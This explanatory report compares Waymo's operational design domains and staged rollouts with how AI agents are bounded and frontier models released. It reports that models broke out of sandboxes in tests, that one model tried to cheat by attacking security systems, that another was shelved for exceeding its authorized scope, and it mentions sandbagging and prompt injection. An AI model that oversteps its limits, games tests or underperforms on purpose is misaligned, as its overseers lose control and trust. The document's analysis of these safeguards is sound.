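*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) was an early proposal to extend ODDs from cars to AI in general. Khlaaf's argument starts from how engineers assess risk, which is to list the hazards, then estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Both estimates depend on the use. A chatbot that invents a date is a nuisance in a pub quiz, but it could cost a tenant their home if the date is a court deadline. Without a stated use, an assessor has no basis for either estimate, and a general model has too many possible uses to work through. Khlaaf therefore called evaluating such models "intractable" without an operating envelope.

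Her solution is to assess risk separately for each intended use. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a hospital can assess a model for summarizing patient notes before anyone has worked out how to assess it for every possible task.

Khlaaf's version of an ODD has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and money. The application category has 17 sample areas, including law, health and journalism. This is a good checklist for finding risks but too coarse to serve as a boundary. "Law" covers both explaining a parking fine and drafting a murder defense, so a program couldn't use the word to decide which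 requests to accept.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by considering hazards. When a system has a specific function, engineers can use that function and its surroundings to anticipate much of what might go wrong. They can also remove abilities the function doesn't need. For example, a medical advice service doesn't need to query its language model about how to make chemical weapons, so its designers should make such queries impossible. The developer of a general-purpose model has to consider every function people might want from it and every place they might use it.

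Bloomfield and Rushby also describe domains much smaller than a city, called micro-ODDs. They would surround an AI driver with simple backup systems, each suited to one situation, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. In heavy traffic, the backup might be a radar that triggers emergency braking. On a highway, it might use cameras to look further ahead and control the speed. A detector recognizes the situation and selects the right backup. The AI driver then does not need to be fully trustworthy, provided the detector and the backups are reliable. Reliable detection is plausible for telling a traffic jam from an open highway, which may not require AI.

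### Proposals for agents

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to AI agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They define an ODD as a certified subset of the states the world could be in while the agent is running. Before the agent acts, separate software estimates the current state and checks whether it falls inside the ODD. The ODD has five dimensions: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as the time and who is present), who has authorized what, and social limits such as privacy.

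In the paper's example, a caregiver sends a service robot to check on people in three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to another room is dim but still within the domain, so the robot may go there at a limited speed.

The speed limit belongs to what Bensalem and colleagues call the autonomy envelope, written (L, Π, H). L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is how long the agent may continue before a checkpoint. For an office agent, L might be "draft, but ask before sending", Π might be the calendar and the email drafts folder, and H might be ten actions. The envelope determines how freely the agent may act once the ODD allows it to act. When conditions get worse, a company could tighten the envelope without shutting the agent down.

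An agent that stays inside its domain can still be unsafe, because it could misunderstand the instruction or carry it out badly. Bensalem and colleagues therefore supplement the domain check with a check on the plan beforehand and another on the actions as they happen. If each of the three checks succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance that all three succeed is at least 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 − 2 = 0.97, however their failures are related. Getting trustworthy values for these probabilities is harder, because each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it and the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply. The researchers regard this problem as unsolved. Their position paper argues for the design but doesn't report testing it on working agents.

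*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about which limits people can write down. It reviews 80 benchmarks (standard sets of tests) for the safety and security of agents, looking for rules that apply to the agent across all its tasks and are precise enough to check.

| Kind of agent | Benchmarks | With checkable rules for the agent as a whole |
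|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 55 | 0 |
| Domain-specific | 25 | 5 |

One checkable rule bars an airline agent from canceling a trip if the customer has already flown any part of it. Another benchmark tells the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" without defining the word. Benchmarks reflect researchers' interests as well as what is possible, so the count of zero doesn't prove that nobody could write checkable rules for a general agent. The result does fit Hong and colleagues' explanation that a fixed job and a short list of tools make it possible to enumerate the rules.

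The researchers then examined 126 rules for customer service agents, in-car assistants and medical records assistants. Ordinary program code could enforce 93 of them (74%), nearly always with simple checks. The share was lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57 (60%). A language model had written those rules, so they are a less reliable guide to what a hospital would want.

### What a written domain can miss

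Engineers struggle to describe the domain even for much narrower systems. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that the range of a single condition is often obvious, but how conditions affect each other can be almost impossible to define in advance. An aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on the weather and visibility.

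They propose building the domain from recorded data. Each recorded set of conditions is a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, such as altitude or speed. A new set of conditions gets a score between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each recorded point, and the scores combine as follows:

α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

If only two recorded points are nearby, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, the combined score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The new conditions are inside the domain if this score exceeds a chosen threshold.

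This works for quantities that an instrument can measure, such as altitude, but the meaning of a customer's message can't be measured that way. A neural network can turn sentences into numbers so that similar sentences are close together, but closeness can be misleading. "Refund the order to my card" and "refund the order to this card" differ by one word, and the second could be an attempted theft. Christensen and colleagues avoided learned detectors because such a detector would need its own safety assurance and its own ODD. An agent's developer can't easily avoid them, since software can hardly judge the meaning of a sentence without a language model.

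A more basic problem is that people write the domain in human terms. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that a machine-learning system has an actual domain, the set of inputs it handles well, which can differ from the written one. In their example, image-recognition software identified street art on a building as a bus. People list fog and rain because those conditions are difficult for people, but the system may have trouble with something nobody thought to list. Ryan and McDermid warn that relying on the written domain leads to false confidence.

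Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes looks like a gap between the written domain and the actual one. Ryan and McDermid propose that engineers probe the trained system to find such gaps and then design safeguards for them, although they are unsure how feasible this is. Meanwhile, a company can still use a written domain if it treats the description as a claim to test.

A further difficulty with general-purpose systems is that whether a request is acceptable can depend on facts outside the conversation. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a person who asks a model to rewrite some text. The person may be improving their English or disguising plagiarism, and the text can be identical in both cases, so no description of permitted inputs can separate them.

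Some users also try to get past the limits. A user can rephrase a forbidden request a hundred times, and a stranger can plant instructions in a web page for an agent to read, which is called prompt injection. By contrast, rain is not a deliberate attack on a Waymo car's sensors, and a passenger can't persuade the car to enter a closed freeway. An ODD describes conditions, so even a complete one gives little protection against an attacker who stays within them.

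Finally, a general-purpose model enters all its domains at once. Waymo could drive in Phoenix for years before it went to San Francisco, but people can ask a chatbot about medicine, tax, chemistry and marriage on the day it is released. Khlaaf's separate assessment for each use would require the developer to do hundreds of assessments before release, or to release the model first and assess its uses afterwards.

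Some of this also applies to Waymo. Its domain includes all the strange things that pedestrians do without listing them, and the company relies on a system that can cope with situations nobody described. But a Waymo always has the same job, and its engineers can see that they are discovering new dangers less and less often. Users of a general-purpose model keep inventing new jobs for it, and each more capable model makes more of them possible.

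### An agent that handles refunds

An operational design domain works much better for a narrow product. Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) recommends placing every claim about an agent's abilities in a hierarchy of domains and tasks. For this agent, the hierarchy might run from customer service to refunds to faulty or missing items. The shop could write the rest of the operational design domain in six entries and widen it in three steps.

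| Entry | First domain | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Refund items that never arrived or arrived broken | Same | Same | Add items that don't match their description |
| Tools | Look up orders and deliveries, refund the original card, message the customer | Same | Same | Add a photo viewer |
| Data | The logged-in customer's orders from the last 30 days | Same | Same | Add the customer's photos and the product page |
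| Spending limit | $50 per refund, $2,000 a day in total | $50 per refund, $20,000 a day | $300 per refund, $20,000 a day | Same |
| Reversibility | Staff can cancel a refund for 24 hours before it is paid | Same | Same | Same |
| Number of cases | 100 a day | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a day | 1,000 a day, with at most 50 of the new kind |

Most of these entries are precise enough for ordinary code to enforce. Before the refund tool pays anything, it can check that the order belongs to the customer, that nobody has refunded it already and that the amount is within the limit. This is much safer than only putting the rules in the agent's instructions. On a benchmark of customer service tasks, Hong and colleagues found that GPT-4o broke a rule in 52% of runs and the newer GPT-5 in 20%. Today's models may well do better, but a shop that checks the amount in code doesn't have to rely on that. Agents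 were also at least as good at completing their tasks with the code checks in place, possibly because an agent that gets an error message can try something permitted instead.

Step 1 adds only cases, so evidence from the first domain should carry over well. If staff have checked 3,000 refunds and found no mistakes, the 3/n rule puts a 95% upper bound of one in 1,000 on the error rate. At 1,000 cases a day, the shop would expect at most about one wrong refund a day, costing no more than $50. The shop needs only a month to gather this evidence because its mistakes cost little and it handles many cases, whereas Waymo needs hundreds of millions of miles for a comparable argument about deaths.

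Step 2 raises the limit per refund to $300. The daily total stays the same, so the maximum daily loss doesn't change, but the earlier error rate is now a poorer guide. Few fraudsters would bother to invent a story for $50, and more would do it for $300. Letting a self-driving car operate in fog doesn't make the fog worse, but raising a refund limit can attract fraudsters whom the old limit kept away.

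Step 3 adds a task that requires judgment. Code can check an amount, but it can't tell whether a sofa in a photo is the shade of blue on the product page. Hong and colleagues found the same division in their airline rules. For example, an agent was supposed to offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asked, and a program can't reliably tell whether a customer has done so. The shop therefore allows only 50 of the new cases a day, much as Waymo caps the miles of a limited release. It also keeps the 24-hour delay, since dropping it in the same step would make any rise in losses harder to explain.

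#### When a case falls outside the domain

The shop also needs an equivalent of the minimal risk condition. A reasonable one is that no payment is half finished, a named member of staff has the case, and the customer has been told when to expect an answer. The agent can reach that state in different ways:

- If a refund is over the limit, the agent prepares it and puts it in a queue for approval.
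- If the customer wants something else, such as a new delivery address, the agent passes on the conversation with a short summary.
- If the message is unclear, the agent asks one question and hands the case over if the answer doesn't help.
- If the payment system fails partway through, the agent freezes the case until someone confirms whether the money went out, because trying again could pay the customer twice.

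The system will sometimes annoy customers by asking questions or handing them over to a person, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends that, in high-stakes uses, a system ask for clarification or refuse to answer rather than make a confident error. There must also be enough people to take the cases it hands over. If a courier loses a truckload of parcels and 600 customers' cases exceed the system's limits in one morning, they will pile up much as Waymo's cars did during San Francisco's power outage.

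The written domain can still miss something important. Suppose a customer writes that her $40 kettle arrived with a cracked base and gave her an electric shock. The task, data and amount are all within the limits, so the agent refunds her and closes the case. Nobody tells the people responsible for product safety. The shop can add a rule about injuries once it has thought of the problem. Waymo's written domain similarly left out standing water.

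### A general assistant with a browser and a terminal

A developer could try to fill in the same six entries for a general assistant that can use a web browser and a terminal (a program that runs typed commands).

| Entry | What the developer can write | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Anything the user asks, apart from prohibited uses | Nearly everything |
| Tools | A browser and a terminal | Every website, and any program the assistant can install or write |
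| Data | One folder, and a browser with no saved passwords | Whatever is on the web pages it opens, including planted instructions |
| Spending limit | A payment card with a $100 limit | Commitments that don't go through the card, such as accepting a contract |
| Reversibility | Work on copies of files, and ask before sending or deleting | The effects of anything already sent, posted or bought |
| Number of cases | A cap on users, sessions and commands | How much one command does, since a single line can delete thousands of files |

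The developer can't fill in the tasks entry. A list of prohibited uses can't replace it, because an ODD describes what engineers designed the system to handle, and a list of exclusions implies that they designed it for everything else. For example, if Waymo defined its domain only by the few streets it excludes, the domain would include the rest of the world.

The general assistant's tools entry looks complete but limits it very little, because a terminal can do almost anything a computer can. Of the two systems, naming the permitted tools in Bensalem and colleagues' autonomy envelope strongly restricts only the refund agent, whose tool does one thing.

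The last three entries are more useful. A developer can cap spending, keep copies of files and limit the number of commands without predicting what anyone will ask. These limits reduce the damage from a mistake but provide no evidence of how often mistakes happen. They are worth having for the same reason as a cap on miles, and a developer could relax them one at a time.

Copies and confirmations can't make every action reversible. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo said that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that AI in the physical world has no refresh button. He was contrasting cars with software, but a software assistant that emails the wrong contract to a client can't undo that either.

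It is also hard to say what the assistant should do when it leaves its domain. Without a boundary around the tasks, it's unclear when the assistant has left. Even if it recognizes trouble, the safe way to stop depends on the task, so the developer can't define one stopped state in advance as the shop did. The developer could have the assistant ask the user before every risky step, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that human supervisors typically either ignore automation or trust it completely, so a user who has approved 40 harmless commands may not read the next one.

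### Bounding the model or the product

The refund agent and the general assistant could run on the same language model. The model behind the refund agent may be able to write malware or translate poetry, but the shop has given it no tools for either. The shop has limited its product without making the model less general.

Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish between a language model that is a component of a larger system and one that is, in effect, the whole system, as in a chatbot. When the model is a component, the surrounding software can check its inputs and control its outputs. Such limits work best on actions. A customer could still ask the refund agent for help with homework, and it might well answer. The shop can reduce this by having the agent choose from prepared messages, but that makes it less helpful to customers with unusual problems.

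Limits on the model itself have to come mostly from training, such as teaching it to refuse certain requests. Training can make bad behavior less common, but it can't rule it out the way a check in the refund tool can. The training also has to work for every product that uses the model.

The two kinds of limit protect against different harms. The shop's limits protect the shop and its customers from wrong refunds. They don't stop a criminal from getting help with malware, since the criminal can use the same model through a less restricted product. A developer releasing a general-purpose model therefore has to consider what people could do with it outside any one product's limits, which an ODD for the refund agent doesn't cover.

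The developer of a general assistant could still get some of the benefit by dividing it into smaller products, in the spirit of Bloomfield and Rushby's micro-ODDs. For example, a travel mode could search for flights and hold a booking but not open a terminal, while a coding mode could run programs on copies of files but not send email. The user could choose the mode with a button, so the system wouldn't need a detector to guess it from the conversation. The developer could then describe each mode, test it, and add new ones in steps. However, people often want help with jobs that cross these boundaries, such as finding an invoice in their email and correcting a spreadsheet to match.

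Responsibility is also more divided than for robotaxis. Waymo builds its driving system, writes the domain and runs the cars. The shop writes the domain for its agent, but another company supplies the model and may replace it. If it does, the $50 limit still holds because it is in the shop's own code, but staff measured the error rate on the old model. Bensalem and colleagues conclude the same about their design, where the structure can stay the same with a new model but someone has to estimate all the probabilities again. The shop could keep its written domain and go back to 100 cases a day until its staff have checked enough of the new model's refunds.

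## What stages do AI developers use, and what does each gate test?

AI developers often release a powerful new model to a small group first, or to everyone with some functions switched off. Under their published rules, the choice depends mainly on whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. In 2026, OpenAI also held back a model because it didn't reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, which is closer to what Waymo asks about its cars.

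### GPT-2 and the first staged releases

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that generates text, in four sizes over nine months of 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the company's concern that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. The smallest version came out in February and had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A version with 355 million followed in May, then one with 774 million, and finally the full model with 1.5 billion.

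Anyone could download each version, so each release expanded the capability available rather than the group of people who had access. OpenAI published the two largest versions partly because it had found little evidence of misuse. But that evidence came from weaker versions, and it would have been a poor guide to how the full model would be used if only the full model wrote well enough to be worth misusing.

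A developer can also learn too little by picking the wrong early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general models, warned that a staged release may not reveal every use, and that outside auditors may soften their criticism for fear of losing access. It recommended a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, but developers still mostly make that choice themselves.

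Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) places release options on a six-level scale: fully closed, gradual release, use through a website, use through other programs, downloadable, and fully open. A developer can move along the scale by accident. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own computers, and someone leaked the model's files 12 days later.

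The strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are near the middle of this scale because customers use them on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. These models differ in ways the scale doesn't measure, such as which requests a model will answer and what it may do without asking for permission.

### How developers limited their 2026 releases

| 2026 | Model | Access | What the developer withheld from everyone else |
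|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Organizations on an allow-list | The whole model |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable for everyone, Mythos for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | Answers to certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests |
| June | GPT-5.6 | A small group of trusted partners | The whole model, for some weeks |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable for everyone, Mythos for vetted organizations | Certain high-risk tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity |
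| September | GPT-6 Astra | Customers in general, with a small group of testers for advanced cyber work | Advanced cyber work |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Some vetted security customers | The whole model |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable for everyone, Mythos for vetted organizations | High-risk cyber tasks and most biology research |

A release can be partial in five ways: who has access, which functions work, what the system may do unsupervised, which safeguards apply, and how much people can use it.

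#### Users and functions

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview mainly by choosing who could use it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS and Anthropic prioritized open-source maintainers and businesses critical to the internet, to let them fix flaws in their code before attackers found them. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) puts the first group at a few dozen organizations. Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. By November, Anthropic was inviting security teams and life scientists to apply through two verification programs, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

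Waymo also starts with invited riders, but a passenger's identity doesn't affect whether a left turn is safe. A user's identity matters a good deal for a model that can find security flaws, because breaking into a server is routine work for a tester the owner has hired but may be a crime for a stranger.

OpenAI gives its newest security tools to the narrowest group. On November 5, it opened GPT-6 Cyber to some customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorized work such as trying to break into a client's systems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. It gave all the tier's other customers the older GPT-5.6 Cyber that day and planned to give them GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks.

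Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported in July that, under its safety framework, Google treats access for trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners as a "low-risk" restricted release rather than a public deployment. A restricted stage may therefore have a less demanding gate as well as fewer users.

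A developer can instead give everyone access but limit what the model will do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable for help with a high-risk task, a classifier (software that sorts requests) blocks the request, and another model answers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 passed such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which wasn't capable enough to complete them.

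Developers can widen what the public may do with a model by adjusting its classifier. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the change mostly removed false alarms. The drop in blocks isn't enough to confirm this, because blocks would also fall if the classifier had started to miss dangerous requests.

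#### Permissions, safeguards and scale

OpenAI widens a model's permissions before the public uses it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that they can connect it to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. A model at this stage can do a lot of damage, even though it has no outside users.

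Customers largely decide which files and accounts to connect, so the developer has less control over permissions after release. OpenAI partly makes up for this with monitoring. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), classifiers check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may review the action and let the task continue, but in a program that calls the model directly, the task ends.

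Safeguards can also vary between customers of the same model. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI restricts high-risk tools to approved network addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. A stolen password would be less useful from any other address.

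Both companies describe scale mostly by naming groups of customers. This limits use only loosely, because one large company could run thousands of agents at once while another uses the model once a week. Waymo can cap the total miles driven with a new release, and a developer could cap the number of agent tasks until it has checked a sample of them.

### What the developers' frameworks test

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas.

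| Area | High: the model can... | Critical: the model can... |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat without human help when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
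| AI self-improvement | Speed up research as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognize partly by a large model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

OpenAI tracks these areas because they could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that crosses a High threshold for misuse must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

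OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This arrangement resembles Waymo's and has the same limitation, since everyone involved belongs to the company or its board.

#### Astra at the Critical threshold

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

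The 2025 framework didn't establish which safeguards were enough, so OpenAI then had to decide. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards, and a critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that the response to Critical models was still missing. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. Two weeks later, it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

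The rating had led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development in the meantime, but the company was still working out what a Critical model requires when it already had one that might qualify. Waymo, by contrast, sets its targets before each round of evaluation.

#### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions required stronger safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities, and committed the company to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, relies on Risk Reports and on plans for safety work called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. It dropped the commitment to pause, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

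One reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may end up with the most capable model. But the exception applies when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut its testing short. California's DMV has no similar exception for robotaxi companies whose rivals are catching up.

In its 2025 framework update, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

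Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also identifies levels of dangerous capability that call for further safeguards. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, told Axios in July that the company wouldn't launch a model that had reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards, and that this hadn't happened yet.

### Competent enough, or too dangerous?

Waymo uses its readiness review to decide whether a car is competent enough for a wider domain, whereas AI developers use capability thresholds to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need a narrower one. Waymo would therefore have a reason to approve software that avoided every collision in its staged emergencies, while Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench gave OpenAI a reason to restrict the model.

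Waymo's reviewers need to watch for tests that make the car look better than it is, whereas OpenAI's need to watch for tests that make the model look weaker than it is. A model might look weaker because the testers gave it poor tools or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The framework allows OpenAI to account for sandbagging by using a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

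Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer also has to show that the safeguards work, which is a test of competence. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's limits, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in OpenAI's previous series, refused 59%. Even at a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have about a 36% chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring for this reason.

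A Waymo review also covers a much wider range of failures than OpenAI's framework does. Minor collisions and blocked traffic count against a Waymo release, whereas an AI agent deleting a client's files would fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms, but the framework's thresholds don't show whether an agent is good enough at its job to be trusted with more of it.

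#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the plan because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. For example, an agent with this fault that was asked to repair one program might change the settings of another without permission. On November 18, OpenAI cited Astra as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

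This decision is much more like one of Waymo's, because it concerned whether the system could stay within its limits. When a company applies to enlarge its cars' domain, California similarly requires it to certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside that domain. A car's software can compare its position with a map, but an agent often has to work out its scope from instructions in ordinary language.

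Astra had done well on this question a few weeks earlier. OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where it could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of tests. In a related test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor, according to Business Today.

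Anthropic runs similar tests but doesn't seem to treat the result as pass or fail. It gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. The rates were 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, both of which Anthropic had released to vetted organizations. Anthropic may have tested those two models only after releasing them, and escaping a weak sandbox in a test is less serious than attacking someone's network. Still, the results suggest that vetted users can receive a model that often oversteps its limits in tests.

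OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside users. These reviews are gates much like Waymo's, since they cover the model together with its safeguards and planned access. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so it is unclear whether it reviews all of them.

The evidence behind these reviews is also less developed. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments like those Waymo uses. But its September 29 guidelines called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results, and left out deployment, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

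### Who outside the company can stop a release?

Neither the European Union nor the United States generally requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Governments can mostly act only after a release, though in the United States they have also sought informal influence beforehand.

#### Europe and the American states

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall it. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

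The law also covers risks that a company's own gate leaves out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, alongside the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the governance framework covers harmful manipulation, although the company decided in 2025 to handle persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also focuses on published safety plans and incident reports. In California, Waymo needs DMV approval before it can add a suburb to its driverless area, but an AI company can release a new model to millions of people once it has published the required documents.

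#### Washington's informal and emergency powers

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026. President Trump signed an order in June asking companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government review 30 days before public release. According to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the administration's request and told the government who they were. OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process a long-term default.

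The government used a much stronger power against Anthropic that month. Within days of Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using it, citing reports that people could get around its safeguards. Mondaq reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and access resumed on July 1.

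Anthropic needed permission for this second start, but the Commerce Department was using export controls, which are meant to keep technology away from particular people and countries. They aren't a good way to decide whether a model has passed enough tests, and a developer can't prepare for a gate without knowing its requirements in advance.

#### Three bills, and who has to prove what

Bills before Congress would give the government more regular powers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which comes closest to California's rules for self-driving cars, would require government testing before a developer could sell any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The House FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

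Anthropic has proposed a higher threshold in its own draft. A federal judge could stop a model at the Commerce Department's request, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

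These proposals differ most in who bears the burden of proof. Missing evidence counts against Waymo, which has to satisfy the DMV that a larger domain is safe enough, but it favors release under Anthropic's draft because the government has to establish that a model is dangerous. Outside testers can supply some of that evidence. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Outside testers can publish a worrying result or warn the developer, but they can't block the release.

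### What gradual release can teach

OpenAI has long argued that it can make its systems safer through iterative deployment, which means releasing them gradually and learning from how people use them. In a summary of its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed iterative deployment as one of the foundations of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Safety at every step* says the company uses real-world feedback to make its AI safer.

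The argument for gradual release starts with the limits of testing. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, it acknowledged that no evaluation can cover every real-world scenario. A company that releases each model while its abilities are still modest can find the problems its tests missed when they do less harm, and fix them before the next model. Gradual release also gives other people time to adapt, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for releasing GPT-2 in stages.

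Some mistakes are much easier to find this way. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might block or delay legitimate requests while it refined the safeguards during the GPT-5.6 preview, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026). To find all those false alarms in a laboratory, a researcher would have to know what thousands of security teams do each day.

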